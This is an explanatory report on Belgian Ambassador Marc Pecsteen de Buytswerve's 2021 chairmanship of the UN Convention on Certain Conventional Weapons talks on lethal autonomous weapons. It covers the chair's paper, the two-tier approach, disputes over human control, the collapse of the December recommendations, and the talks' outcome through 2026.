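# Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve and the 2021 UN Talks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

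## The expert group, its rules and Belgium's task in 2021

Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium chaired the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2021. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments had discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 and had set December 2021 as the target date for agreeing on recommendations. Pecsteen's task was to write recommendations that no state would block. He tried first with a chair's paper in August and September and then with a draft report. The year ended with a decision to continue the talks.

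### The treaty and its consensus rule

The talks belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 125 parties in 2021. It bans or restricts conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and the German journal Vereinte Nationen (2022) ranks it beside the Geneva Conventions as the central legal instrument for that purpose. Its restrictions are set out in protocols, five so far, and each binds only the states that join it. Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, had 96 parties in mid-2022. Another protocol bans blinding lasers pre-emptively. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a new treaty, China suggested in 2020 that states copy that protocol for autonomous weapons. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Schelstraete, 2025), a presentation for the Belgian foreign ministry, puts the open question as "protocol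 VI on LAWS?", using the usual abbreviation for these systems.

A sixth protocol would take at least two decisions, one to give negotiators a mandate and another to adopt what they wrote. Both would need consensus, which in the CCW means that a decision passes only if no party objects. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, calls this "an absolute veto" for every state. Acheson writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that wants these weapons banned, but even routine decisions support this description. In November 2019 the parties had to decide how many days their experts would meet over the next two years. Almost all of them wanted 30. Russia alone opposed this and asked for 20, citing the CCW's poor finances. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*,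 the parties agreed on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021, a total of 20 to 30, with the exact number to be decided later.

The consensus rule applies to wording as well as dates. Delegations go through a draft report without voting, and a phrase that one of them refuses to accept usually comes out, however many others want it. In the August 2019 session, which ran until 3:08 a.m., Russia insisted on changes to every paragraph of the draft conclusions, and the organisers put the text on a screen and tracked the edits. When Ireland and South Africa asked why a passage on algorithmic bias had disappeared, they got no real answer. Acheson sees this as evidence of a bias towards military powers. But Ireland and South Africa had the same veto as Russia, so part of the difference may be which states a chair expects to use it.

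### From informal meetings to eleven principles

The first CCW meetings on autonomous weapons, from 2014 to 2016, were informal. The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years to review the treaty and set future work. The fifth, in December 2016, created a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. Every CCW party may send a delegation to the group, and other states, international organisations and campaigners can also take part. Its original mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that the parties kept this broad on purpose, because after three years of discussion they still held very different views of what the problem was.

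By 2019 states had sorted the possible responses to lethal autonomous weapons into several options, which the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) sets out. Some states wanted a legally binding instrument, either a CCW protocol or a separate treaty. France and Germany wanted a political declaration, possibly leading to a code of conduct. Others proposed better national legal reviews of new weapons, or a compilation of the law that already applies. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States saw no need for further legal measures, arguing that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers these weapons.

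In 2018 all members of the group agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and, as the British disarmament organisation Article 36 (2019) pointed out, added only one more. The annual meeting of CCW parties adopted the eleven that November. Three of them shaped the later argument. Under principle (a), international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including autonomous ones. Principle (b) reads: "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The stated reason is that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Principle (c), the new one, concerns human–machine interaction, which "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life cycle and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. How much interaction a weapon needs depends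 on the operational context and the system's characteristics.

The remaining eight cover a chain of human command, legal review of new weapons, safeguards against hacking and theft by terrorists, risk assessment, the possible use of the technology to improve compliance with the law, and protection for its peaceful uses. They also include a warning against treating the technology as if it were human and a statement that the CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject.

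Principle (c) is vague because states disagreed over the term "human control". Most wanted it, but according to Acheson, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom did not want it in the new principle. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the United States insisted on removing it as a stand-alone phrase from the whole 2019 report. Both camps could accept "human–machine interaction" because it did not specify how much control was needed.

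Finland and France thought the eleven principles were ready for use at national level. Human Rights Watch objected that they restate existing law and give no clear plan for policy, and Sri Lanka told the 2020 meeting that nobody had meant them to serve as the regulation itself. The text seems to support Sri Lanka's view, since a state could accept all eleven and still hold any of the positions on new law put forward in 2019.

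### The 2019 mandate and its deadline

The same November 2019 meeting instructed the expert group to make consensus recommendations in 2020 and 2021 on "the clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework". The group was to base them on the principles, its earlier conclusions and further legal, technological and military work. In CCW usage, the framework means the rules and practices, existing or new, that govern autonomous weapons. Acheson (2019) reported in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called the goal convoluted and ambiguous.

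The chair and many states wanted to add "development" to "clarification" and "consideration" in the group's mandate. Russia replied that the group had no right to change its own mandate and that only the 2021 Review Conference could do so. After months of argument, the parties added the word. States that wanted new rules could now cite it, while states that thought existing law was sufficient could cite the other two. The mandate did not authorise anyone to negotiate a treaty.

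The expert group's mandate ran out in 2021, and the Sixth Review Conference was due that December. Its agenda included the group's report and any proposals for additional protocols. If states missed that chance, they would have to wait about five years for the next Review Conference. Human Rights Watch had already urged them to adopt a negotiating mandate at the conference or else take the subject to another forum, as other governments had done with cluster munitions.

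### The disputed meeting of 2020

The plan had been to spend 2020 on legal, technological and military questions and 2021 on the framework. The pandemic disrupted the work planned for 2020. The June session did not take place, and states then argued about whether to meet online. France, the United States and most others were in favour. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, citing time differences and unequal technology, and Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person. The group compromised on a five-day hybrid session in September.

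Russia stayed away. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 56 participating states in *Diplomatic talks re-convene*, compared with an average of about 90 at earlier meetings, though it attributed the drop mainly to late registration. The meeting took no decisions. Afterwards Russia insisted that the meeting had "no official status", and Human Rights Watch reports that this dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November. The United Nations' *Final report of the Preparatory Committee* (2021) gives only the pandemic as the reason that annual meeting did not take place.

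In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun thought that some states, particularly Russia, may have deliberately exploited the argument over formalities to halt the process. Russia's earlier campaign for fewer meeting days fits that reading. But Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela had shared Russia's practical objections to online meetings, and all three took part in September, so at least some of the states that raised these objections were not merely using them as a pretext.

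The parties had left the number of meeting days in 2021 to be decided at the annual meeting that was cancelled. In April 2021 they settled the year's programme, dates and office-holders in writing through a silence procedure, in which a proposal is sent to all parties and takes effect unless one of them objects before a deadline. The argument about 2020 still continued. Russia submitted a paper on the status of the 2020 meetings on 13 April, and the chair's summary of the September meeting is dated 19 April. Pecsteen sent delegations his first letter as chair on 26 April.

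### Belgium in the chair

Belgium's stated aim was modest. In *Belgium to chair group of experts on the normative framework of Killer Robots*, its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, promised to deepen the substantive discussion and seek consensus recommendations on the framework, which the Review Conference could then adopt. The ministry mentioned neither a ban nor a treaty.

In a 2018 resolution, the Belgian parliament called on the government to work towards a worldwide ban on killer robots and fully automated armed drones. The government's work at the CCW was more modest and sought workable language. Schelstraete lists a Belgian paper of 2017 on how to define the weapons, a "food-for-thought" paper of 2019 with Ireland and Luxembourg, and a joint commentary of 2020 on four of the guiding principles. Belgium also signed a joint paper in 2020 with Austria, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland,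 Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. Ireland cited that paper when it argued that people must be able to interrupt a weapon's autonomous functions and to stop it from redefining its mission without human approval. Seven of the nine states filed a new joint submission in 2021. The other two were Belgium, which by then held the chair, and Germany, which made a submission with France.

FPS Foreign Affairs also claimed that Belgium had proposed the principle on human–machine interaction, and called the principle the "keystone" of the future framework. Schelstraete repeats the claim that Belgium proposed it, but both sources come from the same ministry. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin credit no single state, but their account makes the claim plausible. They name Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom as states that offered substitutes for "human control" in a spirit of compromise, and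 one of the substitutes was "type and degree of human–machine interaction". If Belgium did supply the phrase, it had already found compromise wording for one principle, and Pecsteen now had to do the same for a whole set of recommendations.

A chair of the expert group has considerable power to decide which text delegations debate. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the chair in 2019, proposed an agenda item, put written questions to delegations, circulated informal drafts of the conclusions and convened extra informal meetings. Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, who chaired the group for part of 2020, collected written positions and used them to write a paper on what states had in common. But the group does not vote, so a chair cannot get a proposal adopted without consensus. The idea of separate legal, technological and military work streams failed to win consensus in 2019, and when the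 chair suggested it again in 2020, nothing came of it that year. If agreement fails, a chair may issue a summary on his own responsibility, but it does not commit the group, and Russia had just shown that a state could contest even the standing of such a summary.

As Pecsteen began his task, the European Union (2021) assured him of its full support in a letter of 16 June, which also called the CCW the relevant international forum. In September, however, Acheson (2021) reported in *CCW struggles* that the convention's funds were so low that states might not be able to afford the Review Conference.

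The group also had little time, and the pandemic changed its schedule. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Meeting of the GGE on LAWS*, the group first planned to meet in person from 28 June to 5 July, from 3 to 13 August and from 27 September to 1 October. COVID-19 restrictions ruled out the June session. Pecsteen wrote to delegations on 11 June about an informal online exchange, which began on 28 June in its place. Calling it informal presumably helped, because after 2020 an online meeting without formal standing gave Russia less to dispute.

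The formal sessions then took place in Geneva on 3–13 August (nine working days), 24 September–1 October (six) and 2–8 December (five). The total of 20 days was the most the 2019 decision allowed and, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, more than the group had ever had in one year. Most of the six days lost in June were made up in December, so the group finished on 8 December, five days before the Review Conference opened. Under the first plan it would have finished on 1 October, leaving capitals ten weeks to consider the result.

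Pecsteen's third letter, of 7 July, dealt with the August session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 26 commentaries from states and organisations for April to June, including papers from Russia, China and the United States. Pecsteen drew on proposals like these for the chair's paper he put before the group in August.

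## The chair's paper of August and September 2021

Pecsteen circulated his paper on Friday 6 August 2021, halfway through the August session, and a second version the following Monday. A revision came out on 20 September, four days before the group met again. Reaching Critical Will also lists an addendum on ethics from 29 September. The paper's title began "Draft elements on possible consensus recommendations" and continued for another 27 words, most of them from the 2019 mandate.

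Sri Lanka (2021) welcomed the paper on 9 August and described its parts. The introduction covered the challenges to humanitarian law, ethics and international security. It was followed by a definition, which Sri Lanka called the first text on that subject, then by general commitments and a section on the UN Charter, humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law. Other parts dealt with human–machine interaction, responsibility, weapon reviews and risk mitigation. In a podcast on the revised version, Article 36 estimated that an editor could cut half of it without losing any meaning, because so much of it repeated existing obligations. The organisation also found it "completely ambiguous" whether Pecsteen was describing a treaty or a political document. He probably left this open deliberately, because he needed every state's consent.

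Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*, reports that a handful of states developing these weapons would have preferred a draft report that repeated the eleven guiding principles instead of the chair's paper. Moyes (2021), in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, reports that some delegations also worried that the chair was exceeding his mandate. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, became the paper's most detailed critic.

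### The French-German model

Pecsteen based his central idea on France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), which the two governments had submitted with the spring commentaries. They wanted CCW parties to renounce lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control", at every stage from development to use. Armies could keep other lethal weapons with autonomous functions if people understood how the weapon works, checked its reliability, defined its mission (the objective, the types of target, and the limits in time and space) and took the critical decisions about force themselves. The *Outline* also listed national measures, including training, testing, communication links and a way to switch the weapon off, and proposed a committee of technical experts to follow the technology.

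The chair's paper distinguished between fully and partially autonomous weapon systems. States would prohibit fully autonomous systems as inherently unlawful and regulate partially autonomous ones, which might be lawful. This is called the two-tier approach.

France and Germany presented their outline as a balance between humanitarian concerns and progress in technologies that also have civilian uses. It built on the eleven principles and went beyond them mainly on human–machine interaction. As in 2019, the two countries did not ask for a treaty, and Moyes thought they hoped for a political outcome as early as the December Review Conference.

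France also wanted to keep the scope narrow. Its *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) would exclude from the framework remotely piloted weapons, "automated" systems and weapons with autonomy only in low-level functions. A state could then try to avoid both the prohibition and the regulations by describing its weapon as automated.

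### Testing the key phrase

The prohibition in the chair's paper applied to systems "designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control". Suppose a commander launches an armed drone to attack enemy radar vehicles and lets it search 400 square kilometres for six hours without a radio link. The drone chooses its targets by comparing sensor readings with a stored profile. In the fourth hour, while nobody is monitoring the drone, civilian lorries drive into the area, and some of them resemble the profile.

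The phrase would not cover this drone. The commander ordered the launch, chose the profile and the area, and answers to a superior. This amounts to a framework of human command, however little the commander knows about the lorries. The manufacturer also did not design the drone to operate outside such a framework. Doubling the flight time or the area would make no difference, because the phrase contains no measure of time, space or understanding.

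Moyes's practical objection is that if switching a weapon on already counts as control, the phrase can apply only to machines that act before anyone has deliberately used them. In the podcast, he imagined a weapon that gets up halfway through production and walks away.

His moral objection is to weapons that armies use under orders but that the user cannot understand in practice. If the drone mistakes a lorry for a radar vehicle in a way its commander could not have foreseen, the commander is formally responsible, but their decision is no longer linked to the deaths.

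The legal objection is the most useful of the three because it comes with an alternative. Moyes argued that people have to apply humanitarian law to each attack, so the test is whether a weapon is predictable enough for a commander to judge the attack in advance. The weapon must be understandable and reliable, and the commander must be able to limit where and for how long it operates. The drone probably fails that test, since few commanders could know who will cross 400 square kilometres over six hours. The same drone might pass if it searched an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, although it would be just as autonomous.

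France and Germany had a partial answer, because their outline went beyond the prohibition and also required the commander to limit the drone's mission in time and space and be able to foresee its behaviour. A human would have to approve any substantial change to the mission, which would be difficult during a six-hour flight without a radio link. But the limits "may vary according to the situation", and the requirement that the weapon can be switched off applies "unless technically not feasible". Moyes's criticism therefore defeats the prohibition but not the regulations, though a determined army could get around them. Moyes also suspected that governments might use the phrase to claim credit for rejecting "fully autonomous weapons" without accepting any real constraint, and it is hard to name a weapon that any army would have had to give up.

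### The disputes over substance

Bruun reports that several delegations objected to the distinction between full and partial autonomy for a different reason, because they doubted that regulators could sort weapons by level of autonomy at all. Chile thought the group could leave the characteristics of these weapons until treaty negotiations began.

Delegations also disagreed about the word "lethal". India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping it. Most delegations, including Austria, Bulgaria, Portugal and Switzerland, wanted to drop it because a weapon can violate humanitarian law without killing anyone, for instance by destroying a town's water supply. The word also limited the group's work, so removing it would have given the group more to regulate.

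Participants disagreed about whether humanitarian law requires a human to make certain judgements. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, argued that following these rules takes value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that machines might carry out some tasks in closer compliance with it. Austria's side argued from what it takes to apply the law and France's from what the law states, so quoting the treaties could not settle the matter. Human Rights Watch (2021) took the disagreement itself as a reason to clarify the law. Although France would not accept human involvement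 as an explicit legal duty, it seems to have accepted it as good policy, since its outline with Germany called for humans to judge compliance in each attack.

The choice between human "control", "judgement" and "involvement" follows from this. Control suggests that somebody can still step in after launch, whereas judgement may be complete once the commander gives the order. The drone's commander exercised judgement and then had no control for six hours. Most delegations wanted "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed it. France, which had resisted the term in 2019, now used "appropriate/sufficient human control" in its joint outline with Germany. Pecsteen made concrete proposals for human involvement while a weapon is in use. The group could not agree on them, but it did agree that identifying good practice was important.

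Pecsteen left out any limit on targeting people. The idea came mainly from the Red Cross, whose position paper, ICRC (2021), appeared on 12 May. Its proposals would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, and never people. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported this. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether such limits were legally feasible, presumably because humanitarian law allows armies to attack enemy combatants. Campaigners answered with an ethical argument. In *Statement on ethical considerations on autonomous weapons*, Moyes (2021) told the group on 1 October that a machine that selects people as targets reduces them to objects. Moyes added that armies do not generally use sentry guns autonomously against people, which suggests that some already recognise such a limit. Even so, Article 36 admitted that the idea was less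 established in the talks than it needed to be.

The paper addressed algorithmic bias, which had been dropped from the 2019 conclusions. Pecsteen wrote that data sets "can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias", with implications for compliance with international law. According to Acheson, thirteen states supported the clause, most of them Latin American or European. The worry was that a biased system would misidentify civilians as combatants. India, Russia and the United States opposed it, saying that the group lacked information and needed more discussion, and India added that correct programming can remove bias. Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked for more cautious wording. Palestine asked whether the states waiting for more studies would stop developing the weapons until the studies were ready. The question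 was fair, because those states were confident of the weapons' benefits without further study.

Legal reviews of new weapons were less divisive. Delegations largely agreed that autonomous weapons make these reviews harder and that states should share good practice, but they disagreed on who should set the standard. India found the paper too prescriptive and called reviews a national matter. The group also failed to agree on including human rights law and criminal law in its recommendations, so humanitarian law remained the main focus.

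The paper at first contained little about ethics. On 9 August, Sri Lanka asked for a commitment not to use ethically and morally unacceptable weapons, and Austria and a group of mostly Latin American states also pressed the subject. Pecsteen responded with the addendum of 29 September. Moyes thought the addendum strengthened the paper but objected that it did not mention targeting people. The United States argued that autonomous weapons might sometimes improve ethical standards, because they could be more accurate and offer protection in combat. The group left the matter for future work.

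### What delegations came to share

The paper had no real chance of consensus. Article 36 recalled that delegations attacked it from all directions, and thought Pecsteen was bold to put "possible consensus" in the title. But the paper gave the talks a structure. Moyes saw two camps working within the two-tier approach by the end of August: states such as Brazil and Costa Rica that wanted to write it into law, and a smaller group around France and Germany that did not. The United Kingdom, Russia, India and the United States stayed outside the approach, and disagreed with each other on the content.

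Moyes was campaigning for a treaty and had a reason to report momentum, but Bruun, writing in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, also found growing support for the two-tier approach in 2021. France and Germany also continued to pursue the approach. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) proposed a structure for the next year's recommendations.

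States also moved closer together on how to regulate these weapons. Article 36 found fairly broad agreement that an army should limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, and should understand what the weapon will attack. Because these are all conditions on use, a regulator can treat the six-hour search and the ten-minute search differently without first deciding how autonomous the drone is.

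### The texts of 2025 and 2026

Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, also worked from his own text, which he kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains the wording on which the group had provisionally found consensus. It drops the division into fully and partially autonomous weapons. Its definition covers any functionally integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person has set the target parameters beforehand, so the definition includes the commander's drone.

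The text prohibits the commander from launching the drone if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also says states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. This is close to the test Moyes proposed in 2021. A six-hour search over 400 square kilometres without a radio link would be hard to defend, although the text contains no figures and most of these measures are recommendations.

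The text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the term most states wanted in 2021 with one of the alternatives. The other disputes had less effect on the text. It calls on states to reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets, but no longer mentions gender or race. States would still conduct their own reviews and exchange their practices voluntarily. The text addresses ethics mainly by calling for "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command. It states that states should restrict the weapons to military objects in order to protect civilians, but it does not prohibit attacks on enemy soldiers. ICRC (2026) was still asking for a prohibition on targeting people when the group met for its last session in August 2026.

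On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The definition now covers a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". India, Israel and Russia kept lethality in the definition, although a weapon that can kill presumably still qualifies when a commander uses it only against equipment. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari warns that "operating together" is looser than the earlier "functionally integrated". Read literally, the phrase might make a sensor in a military network part of a weapon because the sensor could supply targeting data. Delegations in 2021 had argued about how much autonomy makes a weapon fully autonomous, and the new difficulty is deciding which components belong to the weapon.

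Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Review Conference that November did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

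States agreed on the word "control" but not on its meaning. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record at the final session that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that human control helps ensure compliance with humanitarian law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. On that view, a government could still decide that the commander's launch order was sufficient control.

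## The draft report of December 2021 and how it was cut down

Pecsteen published his draft report on 22 November 2021, ten days before the expert group's last session of the year. France hosted an informal seminar that month, and most delegations attended. The chair's paper had left open what kind of document it might become, but the draft report could not, because it had to recommend what the Review Conference should do next.

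### A declaration first, an instrument later

Pecsteen recommended that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration consolidating the progress so far, with its substance taken from the chair's paper. He also recommended giving the expert group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". Because a political declaration is not legally binding, governments that opposed a treaty could accept the declaration. With the new mandate, the other governments could expect work to continue afterwards.

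The November draft almost certainly proposed negotiations, though published accounts word the mandate differently. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) quotes it as a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". Acheson's *Good faith and ambition need apply* (2021) reported on 4 December that the draft recommended "the commencement of negotiations on an instrument". Bruun describes a mandate to work towards the adoption of an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems", which is compatible with the other accounts because Bruun quotes only the noun and paraphrases the verb. Bruun's footnote dates the draft to November but links to the revision of 7 December, so Pecsteen may have softened the verb between the two versions.

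Neither quotation includes the words "legally binding", and an "instrument" need not be a treaty. Digital Watch's online overview, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, shows that delegations in 2022 discussed binding and non-binding instruments as separate proposals. Pecsteen's word could cover both kinds. The United States still objected on 8 December that the mandate should not prejudge the outcome, and Bruun reports a concern that "instrument" hinted at a treaty. In 2023 the CCW parties solved this problem by instructing the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

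### The argument over legal form

Most of the states that took a position wanted a treaty or a new CCW protocol. Bruun's list includes Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and Pakistan, the 55 members of the African Union, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay began a newer alliance in 2021. It had eleven members during the December session and thirteen by the end of the year, by which time Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Palestine had joined. Counting every member of the blocs overstates the support, because India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but was one of the firmest opponents of new law at the talks.

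The Red Cross became the pro-treaty camp's most important new supporter when it recommended binding rules in May 2021. The camp argued that only new rules could settle the dispute over whether humanitarian law requires human judgement. Palestine also complained that many of the states that called the CCW the only proper forum for the subject refused to negotiate there, which left the majority without a forum for negotiations.

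France and Germany still wanted a political outcome. Switzerland did not support a binding instrument, but it argued that a political declaration should not be the final result either.

The United States promoted a non-binding code of conduct. Together with many other military powers, it warned that early regulation could deprive armies and civilians of the benefits of more accurate weapons. They argued that states needed to clarify the existing law and agree on positive obligations, or things an army must do when it uses such a weapon. In 2022 the American delegation summed up the argument as "form should follow function", meaning that the group should agree on what limits it wanted before deciding whether to make them binding. That order is reasonable, but a state that never wants binding limits can use the same argument to delay the decision indefinitely.

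The United Kingdom, Israel and Australia also thought positive obligations and clarified law would be enough. On 3 December the United Kingdom and Portugal spoke about a compendium that would map the humanitarian law relevant to autonomous weapons. Palestine and the Philippines were wary because a compendium might suggest that existing law was sufficient.

Russia went further than any of these states. Its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), dated 27 September, holds that humanitarian law "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for these weapons. Russia opposed a binding instrument and a moratorium, and it rejected what it called an artificial division of weapons into bad and good. It argued that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians by removing errors caused by an operator's mental state, physical condition or moral values. It also denied that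 the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, on which campaigners rely, could by themselves justify a ban.

The paper also made further progress conditional on a common understanding of what these weapons are. The definition would have to cover future technology, satisfy scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, and balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Few definitions in arms control could meet all these requirements. In the meantime, Russia wanted the group to keep its existing mandate.

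Russia's paper calls talks on rules of conduct "premature", and the most Russia would support was a non-binding manual or compendium. This contradicts *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022), which describes Russia, like the United States, as an advocate of a code of conduct. The difference between a manual and a code mattered to Pecsteen because a code is at least a new text that states negotiate, and a chair could hope to move from there to a political declaration.

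India was close to Russia on procedure and also wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

China's position is less clear. Bruun lists it among the states that had recommended a binding instrument, which fits its suggestion in 2020 to copy the protocol on blinding lasers. But Vincent Boulanin, who wrote the corresponding chapter of SIPRI's yearbook a year later, does not count China's 2022 working paper among the express calls for a treaty. He groups it with the paper by France, Germany and five other European states, as support for the two-tier approach. China seems to have accepted the idea of new limits but been less definite about their legal form. It also stayed out of the final argument. Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers, *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, has no entry for China on 8 December.

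### From 2 to 8 December

The group began reading through the draft on Thursday 2 December. After two days, Acheson found that most delegations were being flexible, and the Philippines invited "the remaining few" to do the same. Most of the group supported a broader mandate like the one Pecsteen had proposed.

India, Turkey and the United States said on the opening day that the political declaration went too far and used language on which there was no consensus. They wanted it to rest on what the group had already agreed, such as the eleven guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that such a declaration would ignore the progress of the past few years. They had a point, since repeating the principles would have added little of substance. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Ireland and the Group of 11 also said they would accept a declaration only as a step towards something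 more substantial.

Combining the two steps, a declaration and a mandate, therefore protected each of them less than Pecsteen must have hoped. States that wanted a treaty valued the declaration because the mandate came with it, but the United States distrusted the mandate because of what it might lead to.

Not every dispute followed these lines. On 6 December Austria and Cuba pointed out that "human responsibility", a term from the chair's paper, has no legal meaning. Delegations suggested "individual criminal responsibility" or "individual accountability" instead. A weapon's user, the state that deploys it and its manufacturer can all be responsible in different ways. Bruun thought the discussion exposed real confusion about which kind of responsibility delegations meant. A chair could have cleared up that confusion with more time.

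Pecsteen issued revised drafts on 6 and 7 December. The second, issued with one day of the session left, still contained the two-step proposal, in paragraph 55.

On that last day, 8 December, Pecsteen asked delegations to embrace "constructive ambiguity", which means wording that each side can read in its own way. This had worked in 2019 for both the principle on human–machine interaction and the group's mandate. But the word "instrument" was already ambiguous, and that ambiguity was what worried the United States. Russia had even less reason to agree to new ambiguous wording, because it could accept the ambiguous mandate from 2019 and was asking to keep it.

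The group then removed the substantive content from the draft. According to Reaching Critical Will, the day ended with ten further interventions under the heading "On procedural report", six of them from Russia and the United Kingdom, so delegations argued even over the short text that remained. Paragraph 17 of that text records that the group considered proposals for conclusions and recommendations, "but no consensus was reached". The text contains no recommendation on a future mandate.

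The adopted report also lists the options delegations had presented, which are much the same as those of 2019. Its only statement on the guiding principles is that states "may" develop them further.

The group submitted a report, but Russia and other opponents blocked the recommendations. Klare writes, wrongly, that they blocked the report itself. The United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, lists the report of the 2021 session among the group's official documents. Stop Killer Robots, which had reason to stress the failure, wrote on 9 December that the group had finalised its report for the Review Conference. Klare may have made the mistake because the official version is dated 22 February 2022, too late for his article in the January/February issue of *Arms Control Today*.

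### The chair's summary

Pecsteen moved the sections he had written for the political declaration into a chairperson's summary and attached it to the report as annex III. The summary covers humanitarian law and other bodies of law, state responsibility, human accountability, human–machine interaction and ways to reduce risk. Boulanin writes that Pecsteen had "no choice". He could have dropped the material, but then the official record would have contained almost nothing from the year's work.

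The change of status weakened the text. A political declaration would have committed the governments that adopted it, at least politically, and other states could have cited it against them. Pecsteen alone is responsible for the summary, so a diplomat who cites it can show that the group discussed a point, but not that Russia, India or the United States accepted it. In the mandate it adopted nine days later, the Review Conference told the group to build on the "recommendations and conclusions" in its reports, but annex III contains none that the group had agreed to.

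This was the second such summary in eight months. The two covered two years of substantive work but committed nobody to their contents. The first, dated 19 April 2021, dealt with the disputed meetings of 2020. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, it offered several points as a possible basis for consensus. One was that using a weapon is unlawful if nobody can limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. Another was that a commander must exercise judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon.

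Russia also objected formally to a chair's summary. UNODA lists a Russian paper, working paper 10 of 2021, on "the status of the summary of the Chairperson". The title could refer to either the April or the December summary, and the list gives no date. The April summary is more likely. Working paper 11 is a British contribution on possible consensus recommendations, which the United Kingdom had little reason to file after the talks on those recommendations had collapsed. If the numbers follow the order of filing, Russia submitted its paper before the December summary existed. The series also includes texts that states had first circulated months earlier, so it could include a Russian position from the spring.

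Russia's paper of 13 April on the 2020 meetings is a separate document, which Reaching Critical Will lists under its own title. This evidence is not conclusive, but it would be unsafe to cite working paper 10 as an objection to annex III. Working paper 10 does show that Russia was willing to dispute chair's summaries, so a chair who issued one to preserve disputed material could expect another dispute about the summary.

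In its 2023 report the group restored some of the lost substance, agreeing that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of a weapon's operations, and that they must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. Russia had already written in September 2021 that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make autonomous weapons more predictable and so promote compliance with humanitarian law. Every state could probably have accepted a sentence on such limits in December 2021. It may have been lost because Pecsteen had placed such material in a declaration that several states did not want, beside a mandate that Russia rejected outright.

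### Who blocked the recommendations

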